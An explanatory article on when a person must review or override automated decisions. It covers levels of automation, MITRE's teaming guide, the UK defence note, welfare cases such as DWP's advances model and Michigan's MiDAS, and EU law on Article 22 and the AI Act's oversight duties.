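# When a human must review or override an automated decision: thresholds in guidance and the evidence that they work

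## What is a threshold for human oversight?

A threshold for human oversight is a rule that sets when a person must review an automated decision, approve it, or be able to override it. Governments, armed forces, airlines, hospitals and software companies all write such rules. They are part of human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task, each with defined roles and authority. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that these teams differ in how much control the machine has over a given function and when it has that control. Engineers grade the machine's share of control on scales called levels of automation.

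A threshold for human oversight determines which cases go to a review point, the step where a person looks at a case and can change the outcome. An override is when that person replaces or cancels the system's output.

A benefits office might use a tool that checks each payment before it goes out. The tool labels the payment legitimate or fraudulent and can block it without human approval. It can wrongly block an honest claimant's rent money or let a payment to a fraudster through. An officer reviews some of the payments, and the office must decide which ones.

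The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a milder version. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The department paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25. A machine-learning model gives each request a risk score and, according to the legal magazine Counsel, flags to staff those that score above a threshold. According to the department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee then approves or declines the request, so the model cannot refuse anyone by itself.

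### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on human oversight uses the metaphor of a loop to describe the person's role. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can change the decision before it takes effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test of what would happen without the person. If no decision would be made, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision would still be made, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. In the benefits office, an officer who must sign before a payment is stopped is in the loop. An officer who has 48 hours to cancel a stop before it takes effect is on the loop.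 If the tool stops the payment at once and the claimant can only appeal, the officer is out of the loop.

The test concerns the person's position in the decision process, not the quality of their review. For Baum and Laux, a compulsory signature counts as a gate however routine it has become, so an officer who signs four hundred stops in a morning without opening a file is still in the loop. They treat effective oversight as a further requirement, under which the person must also have the capacity, information and authority to intervene.

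The answer also depends on which decision is meant. At DWP, a person is involved in every refusal of an advance, but not in every payment. The department's figures on delay compare high-risk requests that an employee approved with requests that were "approved automatically", meaning that no employee reviewed them before payment.

Some confusion arises because the phrase "human in the loop" comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections can also train the model. Researchers who study operators use "out of the loop" in another sense, to describe someone who is supposed to be monitoring a system but has lost track of what it is doing. An officer whose job is to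 be "on the loop" can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense.

### Five ways to choose the cases

The simplest threshold is based on the kind of decision. For example, the tool may release payments by itself, but only an officer may stop one. The main advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on the tool's estimate of its own reliability. Some guidance calls for more than one reviewer. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes an independent check by more than one person for high-impact decisions, such as withdrawal of funds.

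It is hard to say where an automated decision begins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and an organisation can require human review between any two of these stages. In October 2026, DWP told MPs in a written answer, published as *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported a trial in which a model picks existing claims for review while staff make all the decisions. Being picked takes up the claimant's time and causes worry, even if the claim is not refused. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation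 should presume that the system is deciding and arrange oversight to match.

A threshold can instead be based on severity and reversibility, because two stops of the same kind can do very different damage. Holding a small top-up for a day does much less harm than cutting off a household's only income and recording a finding of fraud. The office might let the tool place a short hold by itself but require an officer for anything above a certain sum, or for any finding of fraud. DWP's own scheme has some reversibility, since a person refused an advance can ask again and the refusal does not end the underlying claim. Honest requests that the model refers take a median of one day longer. A day may still matter a good deal to someone with no money, so the office has to judge how bad the harm is before a reversal as well as whether a reversal is possible.

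A confidence cutoff uses the system's own score to decide which cases need human review. The tool handles payments that score above the cutoff, and an employee handles the rest. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies' AI systems, includes such a cutoff, and people review whatever scores below it before anyone acts on it. The DWP score is instead a probability of fraud, and an employee reviews the payments with the highest scores. A score of 0.97 is a high-confidence prediction of fraud, so under a pure confidence rule the tool would stop that payment without review and send payments scoring near 0.5 to the employee.

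A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person misses the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. The 2025 EDPS paper warns that systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may proceed if nobody built a way to hand the case over. In the paper's welfare example, a tool should pass a case to a person when income records conflict with the declared income, or when there is hardship that no document shows.

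A threshold can fail when there is too little time for review. If a payment is due at nine tomorrow morning and the officer's queue is two days long, the rule needs a default, either to pay or to hold, and that default decides the case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and defend, proposes requiring human approval only when the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the action should stay within limits that people approved beforehand. The benefits office could decide in advance that the tool may hold any payment under £100 for 24 hours but do nothing more drastic. People would still control the range of permitted actions, though not each payment.

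Finally, the officer can check a random sample of payments. This catches few individual errors. If 1,000 unreviewed payments contain 20 errors, a 10 percent sample, the illustrative rate for auditing decision logs in the EDPS checklist, will contain about two of them. Random sampling is useful because the office learns about cases that no other rule selected for review. An officer who checks a batch before the office releases it can still change the decisions in it, while reading last week's logs can change only future decisions. DWP mixes a randomly selected control group in with the high-risk requests, and does not show the employee the risk score or disclose that the model made the referral.

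In practice, thresholds usually combine several of these rules, and there is no generally accepted way to combine them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning systems, lists four open questions: when to trigger human intervention, which cases to review first, who should review them and how to resolve disagreements.

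### Two claims behind every threshold

Anyone who relies on a threshold for safety assumes both that the right cases reach a person (routing) and that the person will correct any wrong decisions they receive (correction). Each assumption needs its own evidence, but it is easy to present evidence about routing as though it covered both.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the agency's review of 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. The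 computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and then passed it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those findings.

So nearly ten thousand findings that were later reversed had already gone to a person, who did not correct them. The gap between 85 and 44 percent does not show how much the investigators helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. A reversal also does not mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

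Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report from earlier that year, suggests why the investigators did not help more. It covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and inferred work in weeks for which the claimant had reported none. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, but an investigator who followed it correctly would have confirmed the mistake.

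The British figures are better, but they are almost entirely about routing, meaning which cases are sent to staff. DWP reports that its model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet staff were no more likely to reject their requests. Both results count a referral as correct when the employee refuses the payment, so they cannot show how often the employee is wrong.

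Even the evidence on routing is incomplete. The department's most senior official told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but that the department had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of requests that were fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Without one, nobody can say precisely how many fraudulent requests were scored low-risk and passed without human review.

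### Counting what a reviewer does

Testing the correction claim requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. In an invented example, the benefits officer reviews 1,000 of the tool's decisions, some to pay benefits and some to stop them, and an independent recheck later determines whether each decision was correct.

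| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer kept the decision | 970 | 8 | 978 |
| Officer changed the decision | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The officer caught 12 of 20 errors, a catch rate of 60 percent, and spoiled 10 of 980 correct decisions, a wrongful override rate of about 1 percent. Because correct decisions are so much more common than errors, the review only reduced the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 18 (the 8 missed and the 10 spoiled). Whether that justifies reviewing a thousand files depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a formula can take into account.

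The benefit shrinks further because the officer reviews only the cases the threshold sends. If the tool made 50 errors that month and the threshold sent only these 20 to the officer, who caught 60 percent of them, the office corrected 12 of the 50 errors, or 24 percent.

The figure an office is most likely to have is the rate at which the officer agrees with the tool, which is 97.8 percent in this example. A manager cannot tell from this rate whether the tool is excellent or the officer is inattentive. An officer who caught all 20 errors and wrongly overrode 2 correct decisions would also agree 97.8 percent of the time, and would leave 2 wrong decisions. An officer who caught no errors and wrongly overrode 22 correct decisions would have the same agreement rate but leave 42 wrong decisions. A perfect officer would agree 98 percent of the time, and one who accepted every decision without opening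 a file would agree 100 percent of the time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a partial remedy: comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This comparison identifies an officer who never opens a file, but not one who reviews files poorly. The officer in the table overrides 2.2 percent of decisions, close to the machine's error rate of 2 percent, and still misses eight errors.

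The table also doesn't show why the officer missed them. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. But people also accept automated recommendations for reasons that have little to do with trust. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the 2025 EDPS paper reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019, many employees passed automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. From the agreement rate alone, an office could not tell whether staff agreed because of automation bias, pressure from managers or volume targets, or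 because the tool was right.

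## How do human-machine teaming guides decide what a human keeps?

Guides to human-machine teaming are for system designers, who use them before anyone has measured how well a reviewer performs. At that stage the designer has to decide which decisions the machine may make alone, which need a person's approval, and how a person can take over. The guides give designers terms for describing these choices and a method for thinking about them, but mostly leave the choices to the designer.

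### Scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle's arms and sensors. Their original table of ten levels ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

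| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists the options | The choice and the action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The choice and the action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Waits for a set time, then acts | A veto until the time runs out |
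| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Knowledge of each action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The right to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The benefits officer who must sign before the tool stops a payment is at level 5, and the officer with 48 hours to cancel a stop is at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action too late to prevent it. Most arguments about human review therefore concern a few levels in the middle of the scale. The step from 5 to 6 matters because, when the officer is off sick, the claimant still gets the money at level 5 but the payment stops at level 6.

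A single number describes a whole job poorly, because parts of the job can be automated to different degrees. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that splits a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The designer rates the automation of each function separately. The benefits tool could rate high on gathering (it collects bank records without help) and analysis, in the middle on choosing (it proposes stopping a payment) and at the bottom on acting (the officer stops the payment by hand).

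Designers can also use the model to choose the levels. They pick a provisional level for each function and ask how it would affect the people who work with the system, including their mental workload, their situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), their complacency, and the skills they would lose through lack of practice. They then consider how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the parts of the system fit together, and revise the levels if necessary.

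Suppose the benefits office wants its tool to propose stopping payments, with an officer signing off on each proposal. If a trial finds that officers sign without looking at the bank records, the plan does poorly on the complacency criterion. The office might then reduce the automation of choosing to level 2, where the tool lists possible explanations for a mismatch in the records and the officer has to pick one. Suppose instead that the officers read everything carefully, but one proposed stop in fifty is wrong and would leave a family without rent money. The harm from such an error would then be the reason to have a human make the final decision.

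The model does not quantify the trade-offs between these considerations, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much extra reliability would justify moving from level 5 to level 6. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described their approach as qualitative and suggested that quantitative models could add to it.

### MITRE's interviews

MITRE, a US organisation that runs federally funded research centres, has published a much more detailed procedure, the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). McDermott and colleagues begin by complaining that developers rarely use the plentiful published advice on teaming to design working systems. They condensed the research into general requirements. A design team then interviews people who do the job, sorts their answers by theme, and uses them to turn the general requirements into specific ones.

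Each interview takes about 90 minutes. The method requires at least three to five experts for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system and reassures the expert that it will not replace them. The interviewer then asks which of their tasks are hardest and how they use the automation they already have.

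The next step, the critical-decision probe, is a short form of the Critical Decision Method, in which an expert reviews a real incident that tested their skill. A full review of one incident can take an hour, but in the MITRE version the expert gives only quick examples, such as a time when they had too much to do, lacked the information to make a decision, or found it difficult to choose between options.

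The probe's name could mislead a reader looking for a threshold. In most oversight rules, a critical decision is one whose harm is grave or hard to undo, but the probe's sample questions are about difficult decisions, which only partly overlap with critical ones in that sense. Cutting off a claimant's only income may be easy and take ten seconds, so an officer trying to remember challenging cases could well leave it out. The probe is also optional, and McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening or dropping it for experts who can spare only an hour.

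Some of the later questions bear more directly on what a human should keep. The interviewer asks what the expert would not want a digital team member to do, which part of the job they would feel uneasy about handing to a new colleague, and whether the present system gives unreliable information under certain conditions. The question about unwanted tasks is marked as one to ask even when time is short. But all the interviewees are people who do the job or train others to do it. In a benefits office they would be officers, who may know a lot about bad data but less about how a day without money affects a claimant.

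The team sorts the interview notes under ten themes. Four concern what the person can see and understand: what the system is doing (observability), what it will do next (predictability), what deserves the person's attention now (directing attention) and how the display presents this information (information presentation). Common ground means that the person and the system work from the same goals and assumptions, and calibrated trust means that the person knows when to rely on the system. Exploring the solution space means comparing alternative plans. Adaptability is the ability to cope with unexpected events, and directability is the person's power to redirect, stop or override the system. The last theme, design process, holds advice for designers, and the team does not expect it to come up in interviews.

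### From a remark to a requirement

In interviews for an Army planning tool, for example, one interviewee wanted "the ability to fact check before orders are generated". The team filed the remark under calibrated trust, in a subgroup about sources of information. They then wrote a user story, a sentence that software developers use to record who wants something, what they want and, usually, why. In the story, a planner wants access to the information sources behind tasking orders, whether a person or a computer supplied the information.

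The interviewee asked for a check at a definite point, before the tool generates an order. The user story gives planners access to the sources but doesn't say when, so a tool that sent the order first and displayed its sources afterwards would satisfy the user story. A stricter version might read, "The tool shall not generate an order until a planner has confirmed its sources." McDermott and colleagues point out that formal requirements are precise and can be evaluated, while user stories better capture how people work.

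A team can also start from a general requirement and make it specific. One general requirement gives the operator the power to redirect the automation's tasks. In the example of a telescope that runs itself, this becomes one requirement that the operator can change the scan pattern and another that the operator can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. The dome requirement puts the operator on the loop. The designer has to decide how quickly the operator must step in and whether the override should still work in a gale.

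### An override without a duty to look

Under the general requirements on control, the operator must be able to override the automation, take partial or full manual control, and stop or redirect the automation. The automation must not remove the operator from command or prevent the operator from exceeding the system's normal limits when the operator thinks this is necessary. The requirements explicitly do not forbid the automation from starting actions by itself.

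These requirements give people the right to intervene but don't require anyone to review a decision. A benefits tool with a prominent stop button could meet most of them while blocking thousands of payments that no officer had reviewed.

Other requirements cover changing the level of automation. The operator must be able to switch the automation on and off quickly, move between levels, and find out which level suits the situation. The system must detect how busy the operator is and adjust what it does. In the example given, the weather changes suddenly and an operator has to replan eight drone missions at once. An automated assistant notifies the operator that it will start calculating new routes for the operator to review. The operator still reviews the routes, but has to review eight of them while already overloaded.

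Some of the advice conflicts. McDermott and colleagues say that designers should always keep automation subordinate to the operator, but should also consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. One of their examples is an aircraft system that pulls up by itself to avoid the ground. They acknowledge that their requirements may contradict each other, because they do not all apply to any one system. That is a fair defence of a general list, but a designer who wants to know whether the person or the machine should have final authority will find support for either answer.

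The guide also includes an interview for evaluating an existing system, in which users rate each theme high, medium or low. In July 2017, MITRE tried an early questionnaire version on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. Users could easily pause or cancel the vehicles' preset manoeuvres. But manoeuvres that the system had started by itself simply appeared in a list, and users had to investigate why. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until an operator recognised the problem. These findings are useful to a designer, but they don't measure how often an operator would have stopped a wrong manoeuvre.

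### Should the level stay fixed?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) is written for people who plan future forces and is less concerned with how to design particular systems. The ministry's policy on weapons is separate. The ministry treats autonomy as a matter of degree that people can vary from task to task. The human keeps the assessment of risk and, with it, the decision about how much automation to allow at a given moment.

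An operator would let machines handle suitable low-risk tasks on their own and concentrate on important or ambiguous ones. Automatic alerts would have to call the operator back early enough to understand the situation and act. The ministry also suggests setting limits for each role in advance. A watchkeeper in an operations room might, with permission, briefly take over a drone's camera to show the pilot a target, but should not be able to fly a complex aircraft.

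The note gives some numbers for how much one person can supervise. In trials in 2016, operators could manage up to four or five systems at once, as long as no single system needed concentrated attention. When one did, they neglected the others, intentionally or not. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones, provided that the swarm appeared to them as a single unit. A designer could use these figures to check whether a threshold sends people more cases than they can handle, but not to decide which cases a person should see.

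In its note on human-machine teaming, the UK Ministry of Defence divides tasks largely by what people and machines each do well. Machines should get tasks with clear rules and measures of success, and people should get tasks that depend on context. This approach is sensible, but it goes out of date quickly. The ministry lists images among the data that algorithms handle less well, yet acknowledges in the same paragraph that machines increasingly outperform people at image recognition. It also limits the note to "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks, and expects its assumptions to fail if machines come to match people at all kinds of tasks.

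Variable autonomy answers one complaint about levels of automation, that the scales fix the division of work in advance. According to the National Academies' summary, critics also say that the scales lack a scientific basis, are not useful, and treat people and machines as substitutes for each other. The last complaint is the most fundamental. An officer who used to investigate claims and now signs the tool's proposals has a different job, not just fewer tasks. The new job can go wrong in different ways, and you can't tell what they are from a number on a scale.

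David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have studied these scales for many years, defend them. They reply that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters compare how different arrangements affect workload, awareness and performance. Levels can also change over time, and anyone who builds an automated system has to make the decisions that the scales describe, whether or not they use a scale.

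The National Academies' view that Kaber and Endsley have refuted the critics seems too strong. Kaber wrote the paper that opened a journal's special issue on the problem, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. In a response to that paper, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of what they describe as Kaber's own criticism of the evidence. They say Kaber proposed that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions don't match observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial settings to the problems designers face in real ones.

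The defenders are right that levels need not be fixed, and both the MITRE requirements and the British note depend on levels that change. The scales are still a good way to state who has authority over what, but it is much less certain that they can predict how well a person will use that authority. According to the British note, if software filters the information so that only one choice looks rational, the operator has only the illusion of deciding, yet that operator would still be at level 5 on the scale.

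The experiments reviewed by the National Academies give more specific evidence about which functions to automate. Software that brings information together is the most useful and the least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening. Software that handles a function from start to finish, including the action, is the most likely to leave them unaware. Intermediate levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. So a designer who picks level 5 because it looks like a safe compromise has little reason to expect people to make good approval decisions.

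The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the person does. They cite a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and users' preferences, though the research was limited. However, an operator may be too busy to change the level when a change would help most. The MITRE requirements include both kinds but do not specify which takes priority. The priority matters for oversight because a system that takes on more work whenever its operator is busy partly sets its own threshold.

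### A procedure without a number

None of these three documents gives a threshold that a designer could copy. The MITRE guide includes plenty of figures, such as a targeting system's accuracy of 98 percent in dry weather and 93 percent in rain, but no requirement sets an accuracy below which a system may not act alone. The guide also requires automation to draw the operator's attention in time for the operator to intervene effectively, but it doesn't specify the number of seconds. The nearest thing to a limit is the 10-knot maximum crosswind for which an automatic landing system is certified, but that figure comes from the certification, not from MITRE's method.

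More recent guidance on oversight goes only a little further. The EDPS checklist gives its 10 percent sampling rate as an illustration, and an organisation that adopts the time test in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has to measure the times itself.

There are good reasons not to set one accuracy threshold for every system. McDermott and colleagues wrote their requirements to cover everything from autonomous vehicles to software that helps people think, and the harm a mistake can do varies greatly across these systems. Suppose a guide allowed any system with at least 95 percent accuracy to act alone. The targeting system would then need a person's approval only on wet days, although a wrong target is just as harmful on dry ones. A tool that sorts holiday photographs with 94 percent accuracy would always need approval, although its mistakes do little harm.

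People also change how they work once the automation arrives, so a figure that was right at the design stage may be wrong a year later. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to treat a design as a hypothesis about how people and technology will work together, and to keep it open to revision. The UK Ministry of Defence doubts that anyone will find a universal set of design principles for these systems. The National Academies call for further research on when a system should move from one level of automation to another, who should start the change, and how it should happen.

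All of this argues against setting one number for every system, but each system could still have its own. A benefits office could write that an officer must approve any stop above £200, or that the tool must alert an officer at least four hours before a stop takes effect. Such a rule would fit among the specific requirements in MITRE's procedure, which are supposed to be precise enough to test, but no step obliges the designer to write one. A team could complete every interview and produce a long list of requirements without stating which decisions a person has to see. The interviews alone would not be enough to set the figure, because experts can describe the errors they worry about but can seldom say how often the new system will make them.

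## When does the law require a person to review a decision about someone?

In credit, employment and public benefits, the law already singles out some decisions for human involvement, so organisations cannot leave the threshold entirely to their designers. These rules depend mainly on the type of decision and little on how accurate or confident the system is. Most also depend on how much a human was involved in the decision, which is often hard to establish.

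Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €5,000. A credit agency sends the bank a low score, the bank's software recommends refusal, and a clerk looks at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "confirm". The clerk has the authority to approve the loan but almost never does with a score this low. The bank's location determines whether the click counts as human review and what the bank must do for the applicant.

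### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 add the denial of a benefit that the law grants, such as housing benefit.

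The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a ban, so an organisation can breach Article 22 even if the person affected never invokes it. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records.

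An organisation that relies on an exception must still, at a minimum, let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the story and contest the decision. A human has to step in only if the person asks, and by then the decision has usually taken effect. A bank with a valid exception could refuse ten thousand applicants without an employee looking at any of them, provided that someone deals with those who object.

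Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a large enough part in the decision, but the text doesn't specify how large. According to the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's output, without any real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. This standard is stricter than Baum and Laux's causal test, which does not depend on the quality of the review.

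### When a score is already a decision

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

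People subject to a solely automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If SCHUFA was right that the lender made the decision, nobody had to explain the score to OQ, because only SCHUFA had that information.

The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision, reasoning that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. In concluding that the score affected OQ significantly, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, therefore, the agency that calculates it is making an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions. The German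 court seriously doubted that national law on scoring provided a valid exception.

The judgment is about the agency's score rather than the bank's refusal, so it doesn't directly settle whether a bank clerk's check counts as human involvement. But Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says the scores fell under Article 22 even if bank staff took part in the lending decisions, because the staff followed the scores nearly every time. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers' staff behave, which the agency may not know.

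"Almost all cases" is also a kind of agreement rate, so it does not show whether the bank's clerks read the files. This matters a great deal if a regulator uses the figure to judge whether the clerks were reviewing anything, but it hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know how SCHUFA calculated her score.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception, so that a bank could treat automation as necessary even if an employee could make the same decision.

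For the loan, the change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a bank that already pays a clerk to look at applications will find it hard to argue that it needs to decide without one. Under the Commission's wording, having a clerk would no longer undermine that argument.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have shifted position on Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the article's structure alone. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amended the article again. It still framed the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble still let an organisation automate a contract decision even if a human could take it.

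None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament also has a position, which KIberblick, a German site on AI, expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Any line could change before a deal, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

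Whether Article 22 applies depends on how an organisation reached a particular decision. The EU's AI Act instead regulates a system according to its intended use, before it is used to make any decisions. The Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as a medical device or a lift. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness (but not detecting financial fraud), filtering job applications, and deciding who may receive or keep public benefits. An EU benefits office that used a tool to stop payments would therefore probably be using a high-risk system.

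Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
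- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual marking.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the applicant's documents.

The system's provider, meaning the company that supplies it, makes this judgment itself and must document it. However, a system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. The provider of a bank's scoring system therefore cannot argue that the score only "prepares" the clerk's decision. A tool that only translates payslips for the clerk could be judged not high-risk.

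People will disagree about where preparing a decision ends and influencing it begins. For instance, a summary of an applicant's file can sway a clerk by what it leaves out. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and must publish final ones by August 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### What the overseer must be able to do

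Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it malfunctions. The overseer must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the Act. In any given case, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. There must also be a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely.

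These are mostly abilities, which the bank can provide without anyone using them. If its software explains each score and has a working "approve anyway" button, the design may well satisfy Article 14 even if the clerks confirm every refusal. The MITRE requirements likewise include a power to override but no duty to look. Awareness of automation bias is an especially odd thing to require of a design, because a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control whether a clerk with two hundred files to get through thinks about it.

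Article 14 requires human review of a system's result in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a shop's camera against a database of people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, like the face check that unlocks a phone.

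The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. If each of two reviewers wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second reviewer copies the first, the rate stays at one in five. According to the Act's preamble, it can be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically, so a deployer can comply without the two reviewers speaking to each other. But a log with two names would not show whether the second reviewer had seen the first one's answer.

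EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the search output.

### The duties of the organisation using the system

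Most of Article 26 concerns the deployer, which in the loan example is the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties by following existing financial rules.

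The deployer must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

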